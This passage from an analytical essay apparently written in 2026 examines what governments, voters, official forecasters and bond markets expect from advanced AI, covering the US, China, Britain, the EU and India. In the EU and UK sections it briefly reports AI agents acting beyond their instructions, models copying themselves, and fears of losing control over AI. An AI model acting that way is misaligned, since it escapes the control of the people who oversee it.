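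Mint compares Beijing's response to that of President Trump, who called the warnings a hoax the same day. They agreed about the pace of development, but Trump denied the danger and Guo did not. The Global Times argued that shutting China out of AI research would increase the risk of losing control. China's position seems to be that the state can manage the risk while development continues. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang repeated this position in October, when he told foreign executives and scholars that AI needed to be developed, applied and governed, and invited them to support WAICO, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

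On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI and once briefed Xi on the subject, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy instead of rules that limit progress. In February 2025 he had written in the *People's Daily* that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI, a term that usually means AI with human-level intelligence. He expects strong AI and still opposes a slowdown, so his disagreement with Amodei is about what to do. His position depends on someone knowing how to make such systems trustworthy, which Amodei and other advocates of a slower pace dispute.

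## What the public and other governments have grasped

Elected leaders also take their view of AI from voters, whose opinions pollsters measure constantly. A voter can know what AI can do, worry about its effects, or rank it above other political issues without doing the other two. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot can be terrified of AI. An engineer who worries about AI every day may still vote based on food prices.

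### What Americans know and fear

Few polls test what people know about AI. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked more than 11,000 American adults six questions about where AI appears in everyday life, such as in email and online shopping. Only 30 per cent got all six right. Even a perfect score would now be weak evidence that someone understands AI, because a person can know that spam filters use it without knowing anything about agents that write software or break into computers.

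Most polls ask people how much they have heard about AI or how often they use it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two national surveys, of 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. The share who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78 per cent in the first survey and 76 per cent in the second. The share who said they used it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that fall is about four points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Students and office workers may use AI less in summer, or people may have stopped noticing the AI in their phones and search engines.

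| Share of American adults who | Feb–Mar 2026 | June–July 2026 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected AI's impact on the US over ten years to be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Thought government had done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Thought government had done too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) |
| Opposed new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |
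| Supported them | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) |

Each survey has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Comparing them combines both errors, so an answer given by about half of respondents must change by nearly five points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Only the table's answers about data centres changed by that much. Opposition rose by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed both times, so the change did not come from a different mix of respondents. Data centres are the part of the AI industry that people can see and blame for their electricity bills. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten were opposed in a Gallup poll, 48 per cent of them strongly. Annenberg's figure may be lower because a quarter of its respondents chose "neither".

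Concern about AI in general has also been steady since 2023. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2026 it was 52 per cent again, although AI had gone from chatbots to agents that can do hours of skilled work in those three years. Pew asks only which feeling is stronger, so a person whose mild concern had turned into dread would have given the same answer both times. Still, the results give no sign that the public as a whole has changed its view in response to three years of rapid progress.

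Beliefs about work have changed more. Pew found that 71 per cent expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. People seem more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs overall than to worry about losing their own.

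The Annenberg surveys covered AI's effects in 13 areas, including privacy, children's safety online and medical research, but not loss of control, which later polls have included. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September poll of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

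### Why concern does not teach politicians much

When pollsters ask people to choose among issues, AI is not at the top. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities shortly before the midterm elections. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) reported that in May Americans named healthcare costs, the deficit and inflation among the country's big problems.

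Political scientists call an issue's rank among people's concerns its salience, which can change while opinions stay the same. Butler's *Americans most concerned about inflation and cost of living* describes Marquette University polls in which the share of Americans who named the Iran war as their top concern fell from 24 per cent in April to 10 per cent in July, though their opinion of the war did not improve.

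A survey of fears can easily make AI seem to rank higher among people's concerns than it does. In April, Chapman University found that 52 per cent of Americans were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, the third most common fear on its list. Harm to the economy from AI came seventh. Headlines announced that AI had entered the top ten for the first time, but Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* explains that the researchers had not asked specifically about AI before. People can also fear many things at once, so their fear of AI doesn't show how much it would influence their vote.

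A politician who ignores the public on an issue risks losing roughly this share of the electorate:

*votes at risk = share who disagree with the politician × share of those who would switch their vote over it*

Suppose a member of Congress opposes any new rules on AI, which puts her at odds with the 68 per cent who want more regulation. If 2 per cent of them would switch their vote over AI, she risks losing 1.4 per cent of the electorate. If only half of voters dislike her position on the cost of living, but a fifth of those would switch over it, she risks losing 10 per cent, so it makes sense for her to focus on the cost of living. These switching rates are invented, but real ones would have to be very different to reverse the result. Unless the race is close, she has more to fear from a well-funded industry campaign than from voters who want more AI regulation but vote on other issues.

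Politicians can please these voters without learning much about AI. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races. Its *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81 per cent preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 6 per cent preferred no regulation. A candidate can satisfy the 81 per cent by promising guardrails without knowing whether that means age checks for chatbots or inspectors in laboratories. President Trump told CBS that he, too, did not mind guardrails.

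Public concern about an issue can rise very quickly after an event that draws attention to it. The month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46 per cent of Americans named terrorism as the country's top problem. By August 2026 fewer than 1 per cent did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). If concern about AI rose as quickly, politicians would have a strong reason to act before they had much time to learn about it.

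### Publics in China and elsewhere

Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in the spring of 2024, and 83 per cent of respondents in China said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. A five-country poll published by the public relations firm Edelman in November 2025 found that 87 per cent of respondents in China and 67 per cent in Brazil trusted AI, but only 39 per cent in Germany, 36 per cent in Britain and 32 per cent in the United States did.

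These figures overstate how favourably a typical Chinese person views AI, because Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the party promotes. But these problems don't easily explain a gap of more than 40 points. Many Chinese adults have seen new technology arrive alongside rising incomes, and they may reasonably expect the same from AI.

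The two polls measure trust and optimism, and neither shows whether people in China have heard of AGI or considered what would happen if AI became hard to control. If Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously, these polls give little reason to think public pressure is why.

### Whether people worry about the right things

Public worry may have little to do with what AI does. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving lorries on the motorway day and night, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*. Other people may dislike AI because they distrust large companies or have had a high electricity bill.

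Pew's figures support part of this objection. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 46 to 56 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 59 to 49 per cent. Most of the movement came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Both parties were watching the same technology, so the opposite shifts probably owe more to politics, and perhaps to who was president, than to the technology itself. Technology alone also can't explain the difference between China and the United States, since both countries have capable models.

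Other answers are hard to explain as a vague bad mood. In the spring Annenberg survey, 57 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16 per cent a negative one. In the summer survey, 6 per cent expected a positive effect on privacy and 69 per cent a negative one. People who disliked AI for unrelated reasons would probably have rated it more evenly. Americans' opinions of AI are also fairly stable. The same people's spring and summer answers about its impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 none. CBS News found that pessimism was linked to expecting AI to take jobs, but not closely to age or party.

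Heavy users of AI are less worried than non-users about its effect on the country, but about equally worried about its effect on employment. In the summer survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or frightened people may avoid it, and these surveys cannot separate the two. On employment, 58 per cent of non-users and 57 per cent of heavy users expected a negative effect. Adults under 30 had heard more about AI than any other age group but were the most negative about it, so ignorance alone probably does not explain fear of AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern in this age group is rising.

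People who expect good things from AI often want more regulation too. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on the first survey, 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive impact thought the government had done too little. That group had only 84 people, so the margin of error is about 14 points. Polls can't show whether the public's fears are accurate, and a person can worry about a real danger for a bad reason.

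### Britain

In Britain, politicians outside the government took up superintelligence before the prime minister did. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, but made up only about 5 per cent of the two houses. The government said the bill was not the right approach. It had no frontier AI bill of its own, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

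A politician's signature is weak evidence of what they expect from AI. ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the bill and published the letter. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". A politician could vote for that without believing that AI will surpass the best humans in nearly every field. Nobody may know that a system meets the definition until the damage is done, so the bill also restricts "precursors", the resources that developers would need to build such a system.

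The Labour peer Lord Hunt gave better evidence that he had thought his belief through. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he wrote in February 2026 that his concern came partly from the head of MI5, the International AI Safety Report and Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had warned in December 2025 of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

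Other parliamentarians want a law because of harm that AI can already do. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill to protect privacy and give people a remedy against automated decisions, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. The committee also objected that regulators have no power to test models before release or to block them, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Sobel, who chairs the committee, had asked within a week for one law about future AI and another mostly about present AI. His concern about superintelligence had therefore not crowded out his concern about existing harms, which O'Shaughnessy feared might happen.

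In November a Commons select committee on business and science proposed a law that would apply while companies are developing a model. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training. MPs had heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

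Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the UK government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In a statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) began with deepfake fraud and software that makes fake nude images, then turned to agents that act beyond their instructions. He promised a plan for responding to serious incidents with agents and said ministers were considering how a cyber security bill already before the Lords could deal with loss of control. He thought AI would be as consequential as the steam engine or the internet, and possibly more so. Xi Jinping had made the same comparison in July.

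Burnham's position changed in late November. When he took office in July, AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. A cyberattack then forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and on 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him about the growing risks. The next day he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that AI building its successors without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

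Burnham could explain the mechanism, say who had persuaded him and repeat how unsure they were. That is good evidence that he had thought the belief through, even though he got it from specialists. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The measures announced that day did not include a frontier AI bill.

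The institute had published its warning about loss of control a year earlier. As with computer security before Reagan saw *WarGames*, specialists inside the government understood the danger well before its leader treated it as urgent. The journalist Tom Ough, also quoted in The Week, credits both the attack and the letter for the change. Burnham said that AI tools had been used in the attack, although nobody had yet identified the attackers, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. If he is right, the attack is an example of people misusing AI and is almost no evidence about whether AI will escape human control. The letter did address that question, so if it persuaded him, he was responding to relevant evidence. But if the attack persuaded him, his interest may fade with the memory of it, as fear of terrorism did in America.

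An opinion piece in The Jakarta Post describes the British debate as moving from technology policy into national security, where governments are more willing to impose costly restrictions. The cyberattack probably contributed to that shift, regardless of what it proved.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act began as a response to present harms. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, but placed no duties on general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament added such duties during negotiations, doing most of the work after the release of ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy still opposed binding rules for these models in November 2023, a month before the final agreement.

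The EU's AI Act takes a quite specific view of future AI. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, a level that very few models had reached when the rule was written. Developers of these models must report incidents, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models from theft. The Act's preamble lists examples of the risks, including help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A code of practice from July 2025 names loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always consider.

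European legislators had therefore described, in outline, the kind of behaviour that OpenAI's agents showed two years later. They drew on others' work, since the preamble attributes the list to "international approaches". The Act doesn't mention AGI, but it defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is close to the weaker meaning of the Chinese term 通用人工智能.

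The drafters mainly assumed that the danger would begin when a company released a product. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so lawyers can argue about whether it covers research and testing. The threshold is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a company can make a model more capable without more training by letting it work longer on each problem. The drafters did at least expect the threshold to need correcting, since the Commission can change it without a new law.

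Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and, if necessary, order them to withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical specialists but none of these powers.

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has gone further than the Act. In May 2025 she told a conference on the EU budget that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that they now expected this in 2026. This is one of the clearest statements by any senior politician that their expectations about AI have changed. A group of scientists asked her to retract it, and the Commission's explanation relied partly on public remarks by the heads of AI companies. An official who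 gave less weight to self-interested sources would have moved the date much less.

### India

India has millions of software workers but no company that builds frontier models, so it will get most of its advanced AI from abroad. In 2018 the government's planning body, NITI Aayog, published a national strategy that treated AI as a tool for problems India already had, and concentrated on healthcare, farming, education, cities and transport. NITI Aayog also wanted India to become a "garage" where companies would develop uses of AI for other developing countries too.

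The AI governance guidelines that India's technology ministry released in November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, along with deepfakes, discrimination and threats to national security, which shows that officials had heard the more recent warnings. However, the committee behind the guidelines decided that India did not need a separate AI law, given its current assessment of the risks. That decision was based on what AI does now, and a forecast of rapid progress could have led to a different one. India also has less reason than Britain to form a view on when AGI will arrive, because it has no developer of such systems to inspect or slow down, though it would still have to deal with the consequences.

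Indian planners have looked furthest ahead on employment. In October 2025 NITI Aayog estimated that the technology services industry, which employed between 7.5 and 8 million people in 2023, could shrink to 6 million by 2031. It thought India could instead gain up to four million new jobs within five years with enough training and investment. Planning for two outcomes is part of what a government needs to do when experts disagree. But even in the worse outcome the industry would employ at least three-quarters as many people as in 2023, which would be surprising if AI could by then outperform people at most economically valuable work.

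## What official economic forecasts and financial markets assume

NITI Aayog's estimate covers a single industry. Forecasts for a whole economy are better evidence of what governments believe, because governments use them to decide how much they can spend, tax and borrow. A government that expected AI to do most work better than people would probably project much faster growth. It would also have to estimate the effects on employment, taxes on wages and the pensions those taxes pay for. Investors make a similar judgment when they lend to a government for thirty years, because the interest they accept depends partly on how rich they expect to be when they are repaid.

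### The American budget forecast

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a non-partisan agency that advises Congress, projects the economy and the federal budget ten years ahead. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that the CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the coming decade. Total factor productivity is the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. After ten years, American businesses would be about 1 per cent more productive than without AI.

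The rest of the forecast describes a fairly ordinary decade. These figures come from CBO's February 2026 outlook and two companion publications, *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* and the January forecast.

| | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth after inflation | 2.2% | 1.8% (average for 2027–2036) |
| Unemployment | 4.6% | 4.2% (reached in 2032) |
| Share of people over 16 working or looking for work | 62.5% (2025) | 61.9% |
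| Federal revenue as a share of GDP | 17.5% | 17.8% |
| Federal debt as a share of GDP | 101% | 120% |

Growth of 1.8 per cent a year would make the economy about 20 per cent larger after ten years, whereas growth of 10 per cent a year would make it more than two and a half times as large. The US Congressional Budget Office also expects output per worker to grow more slowly after 2030, although AI should have spread further by then. It attributes the small fall in the share of people in the workforce to changes in the population. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that the main Social Security pension fund is due to run out of reserves in 2032. The fund would last longer if AI raised wages quickly, because payroll taxes would bring in more, but it could run out sooner if AI replaced workers.

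The White House expects growth of 3.0 per cent a year, according to AEI. That is much more optimistic, but the economy would still be only about a third larger after ten years.

Critics disagree about whether CBO has assumed too little or too much. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) summarises a paper by Philip Luck of the think tank CSIS, who thinks it is too early to count on any gain from AI. Output per hour grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022. Luck attributes the faster growth to companies shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. He tested six measures of how much different industries use AI, and none explained it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, similarly found that AI's effect on national productivity so far appears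 small.

These findings describe the past, and AI could still raise productivity a great deal by 2036 even if it had done little by 2026. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Columbia Gorge News that he would now assume "a bigger boost" from AI than the agency does, though he doubted that anyone could know the right number.

### Scenarios of faster change

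Agencies may show a belief in rapid change in their scenarios as well as in their central forecasts. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* describes four scenarios for the next decade. Each increases the cumulative deficit by between $166 billion and $379 billion, which is less than 2 per cent of the $24.4 trillion total. Luck's paper puts the effect of a 0.1-point change in productivity growth at about $300 billion. A transformation of the economy would almost certainly change the budget by far more than any of CBO's four scenarios. In separate long-term work, CBO has examined productivity growth half a point faster than it expects.

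Dynan and colleagues built on that work to create four AI scenarios for the next thirty years. In the most extreme, productivity grows one percentage point faster each year than CBO projects, 6 per cent of workers lose their place in the economy, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Even then, the economy would grow by less than 3 per cent a year. Dynan and colleagues chose the scenarios as illustrations and did not estimate how likely each was.

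Their results for pensions show why a government can learn little about its finances from a growth forecast alone. Half a percentage point of extra productivity growth would leave federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after thirty years than CBO projects. Most of the improvement comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Under current law, for example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, so faster growth would leave pensioners further behind workers. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let spending lag this far, and much of the saving would disappear if Congress raised it.

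### Britain, the IMF and China

In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent official forecaster, projected that underlying productivity growth would rise from 0.7 per cent in 2026 to 1.0 per cent in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*, 2025). In March 2026 it expected the economy to grow by 1.5 or 1.6 per cent a year from 2027 to 2030 (AJ Bell, *OBR lowers GDP outlook and sees CPI on target in 2026*, 2026). If AI accounted for the whole rise in productivity growth, it would be adding 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth by 2030.

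The OBR has estimated that AI could add up to 0.8 points to productivity growth over the next decade, mostly in the second half, according to AllMind AI's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*. That source is an automated summary of a press report, so the figure may be inaccurate. It is also an upper estimate, so it isn't directly comparable with CBO's central assumption of 0.1.

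The International Monetary Fund (IMF) writes about AI mostly as an investment boom. In October 2026 it forecast growth of 2.3 per cent in the United States in both 2026 and 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). The fund assumed that the boom in demand for AI would moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). It wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the boom will lead to faster productivity growth, as quoted in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). It called the medium-term outlook "lackluster". The IMF's earlier *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* listed a reassessment of AI's expected effect on productivity among the main dangers to growth.

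Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the IMF, was much more dramatic. She called AI's effect on jobs "a slow moving tsunami" and estimated that it would improve, downgrade or eliminate around 40 per cent of jobs worldwide. Her remark and the forecast are compatible if most of the effect comes after 2027. Still, a finance minister who used only the IMF's growth figures would have no reason to prepare for such a large change in employment.

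China's AI Plus programme sets adoption targets, but nobody can convert them into an expected growth rate. Reuters' *OECD expects AI boom to help offset Middle East energy shock* (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects Chinese growth to slow from 4.5 per cent in 2026 to 4.2 per cent in 2027. The IMF forecasts 4 per cent for 2027. Both forecasts come from outside the Chinese government, so they don't show what growth it expects.

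### Cautious rules or a belief in slow change

These forecasts are modest partly because of the rules forecasters follow. CBO assumes that tax and spending laws will stay the same and aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. The OBR's central forecast assumes that the government will do what it has said and that there will be no shocks, good or bad, according to its *Forecast evaluation report June 2026*. Rules like these make it harder for a government to justify spending today by counting on a boom that may not happen.

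Central forecasts can also hide a belief in rapid change. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will raise growth to 10 per cent a year and a 70 per cent chance that growth will stay at 2 per cent. The median is still 2 per cent, so someone who read only the central forecast would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had dismissed AI.

The range around a forecast is therefore more informative than its centre. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that growth before adjusting for inflation will average between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent a year through 2036. If inflation is about 2 per cent, the top of that range is real growth of about 3 per cent. If the remaining third is split evenly between slower and faster growth, CBO's estimate implies about a one-in-six chance of growth above the range. CBO therefore allows for an AI boom, but considers it much less likely than the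 imaginary forecaster does.

CBO says it expects so little because technologies like generative AI "typically take years to integrate into business processes", as quoted by Quartz. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument. Carollo and colleagues provide evidence for this view, finding that most American firms use AI very little or not at all, although adoption is growing rapidly. There is also some historical support in research cited by Dynan and colleagues, which shows that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, through the arrival of several major technologies.

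CBO therefore has a considered view of how quickly businesses adopt new tools. But the explanation Quartz quotes is about generative AI applications "currently in production". It does not cover the much more capable systems that worry people who expect AGI.

The rules can't be the whole explanation, because Dynan and colleagues weren't bound by them and still added no more than one percentage point to annual growth. Many economists seem to expect modest effects even when they can assume what they like. Because CBO and the OBR are independent, their forecasts are better evidence of what official economists believe than of what presidents and prime ministers believe. For example, Andy Burnham could warn of a tipping point while the OBR forecast growth of 1.5 per cent.

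### The interest-rate test

Investors lose money if they lend at the wrong rate, so interest rates can be better evidence of their expectations about AI than their public statements. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to devise a test of whether investors expect transformative AI. They first described the test in an online essay and then in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which draws on inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation in many countries.

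Someone who lends money gives up spending now in order to spend more later. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, an extra dollar will be worth less to them then than it is today, so they will want to borrow and will lend only at a high rate. If they think they may be dead, they have little reason to save, and lenders again need a high rate to persuade them. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

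*r = ρ + h + γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* is impatience (how much people prefer to have things sooner), *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. The term *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With *γ* at 1, a person who becomes 10 per cent richer values an extra dollar about 10 per cent less. The table assumes impatience of 1 per cent and a *γ* of 1.

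| Expected growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3% |
| 10% | 0 | 11% |
| 2% | 1% | 4% |
| 2% | 10% | 13% |

Expecting a boom and fearing extinction both raise the rate, so the test cannot distinguish them. It is also much better at detecting an expected boom than a moderate fear of extinction. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction adds up to almost 10 per cent over a decade, but raises the rate by only one percentage point.

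In January 2026 CBO expected ten-year government bonds to yield 4.3 per cent at the end of 2028, with inflation at 2.1 per cent, which implies a real rate of about 2.2 per cent. Yields have risen sharply since. In October CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, based his reasoning on interest rates of 4 to 5 per cent, according to UA.News' *CBO: US needs 5–6% real GDP growth to stabilize debt*. Even at 5 per cent, with long-run inflation of 2 per cent, the real rate would be 3 per cent, which is what the rule gives for ordinary growth and no risk of extinction. If investors were sure that growth would jump to 10 per cent in five years, the ten-year real rate should already be about 7 per cent.

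Chow and colleagues saw low rates on thirty- to fifty-year bonds as evidence that either transformative AI is unlikely for several decades or the markets are badly wrong.

A third possibility is that investors take AI seriously without being sure of it. A bond that pays a dollar in thirty years is worth about 41 cents today at a real rate of 3 per cent, the slow future, and about 4 cents at 11 per cent, the fast one. An investor who gives the fast future a 20 per cent chance should pay the weighted average, about 34 cents, which is a yield of 3.7 per cent. Even at a 50 per cent chance, the yield would be only 5.1 per cent, because the bond's value in the slow future dominates the average. Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence against a general conviction that AI will soon transform growth, but weak evidence against the view that AI has a one-in-five chance of doing so.

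### Objections to the test

If many pension funds and banks expected AGI to cause a boom, long-term interest rates should already have risen, because these institutions could protect themselves simply by holding short-term bonds instead. Few investors may be able to bet on AGI. A fund that sold long-term bonds in expectation of a boom might have to wait years for its profit and could lose clients in the meantime, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die. But the profit from being right about growth would be enormous, since a rise in the real rate from 3 to 11 per cent would wipe out nearly nine-tenths of the value of a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end.

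A more damaging objection is that the rule treats everyone as one average person who gets richer as the economy grows, when the gains from AI may go to a small number of people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who modelled an economy with different kinds of household. In his main calculation, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. This can happen if shareholders take most of the gains and the households that buy safe bonds save more because they expect to have less to spend in future. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found instead that expecting AI to favour the wealthy would raise interest rates in advance. The prediction therefore depends heavily on who gains and what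 people do to get a share.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related point, that economic growth takes different forms. People might respond differently to having more of what they already buy than to being offered something new, such as a cure for a disease.

Government borrowing also affects interest rates, but probably not enough to hide the effect of a boom. Swagel estimates that each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises long-term rates by 0.015 percentage points. CBO projects that debt will rise from 101 to 120 per cent of GDP, which would add about 0.3 points, compared with the 8 points that separate the slow and fast futures in the table. Deficits push rates up, so they can't explain why rates are low. But they make small movements hard to interpret, and the recent rise in yields came during a war and a surge in oil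 prices, so it isn't good evidence that investors now expect AGI.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how bond yields changed when there was news about AI. The latest version, from July 2026, covers US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took a new model as a sign of a coming boom, simple economic theory predicts that yields would rise. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

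Under the Ramsey rule with a *γ* of 2, the average fall in yields around a release implies that investors lowered their forecast of growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance they assign to an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 points. Either would be an odd reaction to rapid progress, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They cannot say which is right. Thirty dates is a small sample, but the result held when they dropped the most influential releases and compared it with other market news. It is good evidence that bond investors have noticed AI. It also considerably weakens the original test, because if good news about AI lowers yields, low yields can't show that investors expect nothing from it.

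### Capital spending and share prices

Companies are spending as though AI will matter a great deal. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. That helped the economy grow at a rate of 3.4 per cent, the fastest in a year. Wachter and Wachter, cited by Andrews and Farboodi, conclude that spending on this scale by the big technology companies implies high expected growth, with a lot of uncertainty.

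The National Memo's *Fiscal Hawks Are Wrong, But We Should Still Reduce Deficits* (2026) argues that the technology companies' data centres make sense only if productivity growth surges, which CBO does not forecast. It calculates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would make the American economy about $3.6 trillion larger in 2036 than CBO projects.

Heavy investment in AI could be consistent with modest growth forecasts, for two reasons. First, a company may sensibly build data centres that it thinks will probably lose money, because the possible profits are so large. Spending $100 billion for a 10 per cent chance of $2 trillion in profits, for example, has an expected return of $200 billion. Investors may value AI developers highly for the same reason. Second, companies can profit from AI without the economy growing much faster, by taking customers from rivals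 or replacing staff with cheaper software, in which case part of the shareholders' gain is a loss to those rivals or workers.

The current boost to growth comes mainly from building AI rather than using it. Some of the boost goes to other countries, because America imports many of the chips, and Rainey reports that data centres have crowded out house building. A country could get the same boost from building railways, even if few passengers later used them.

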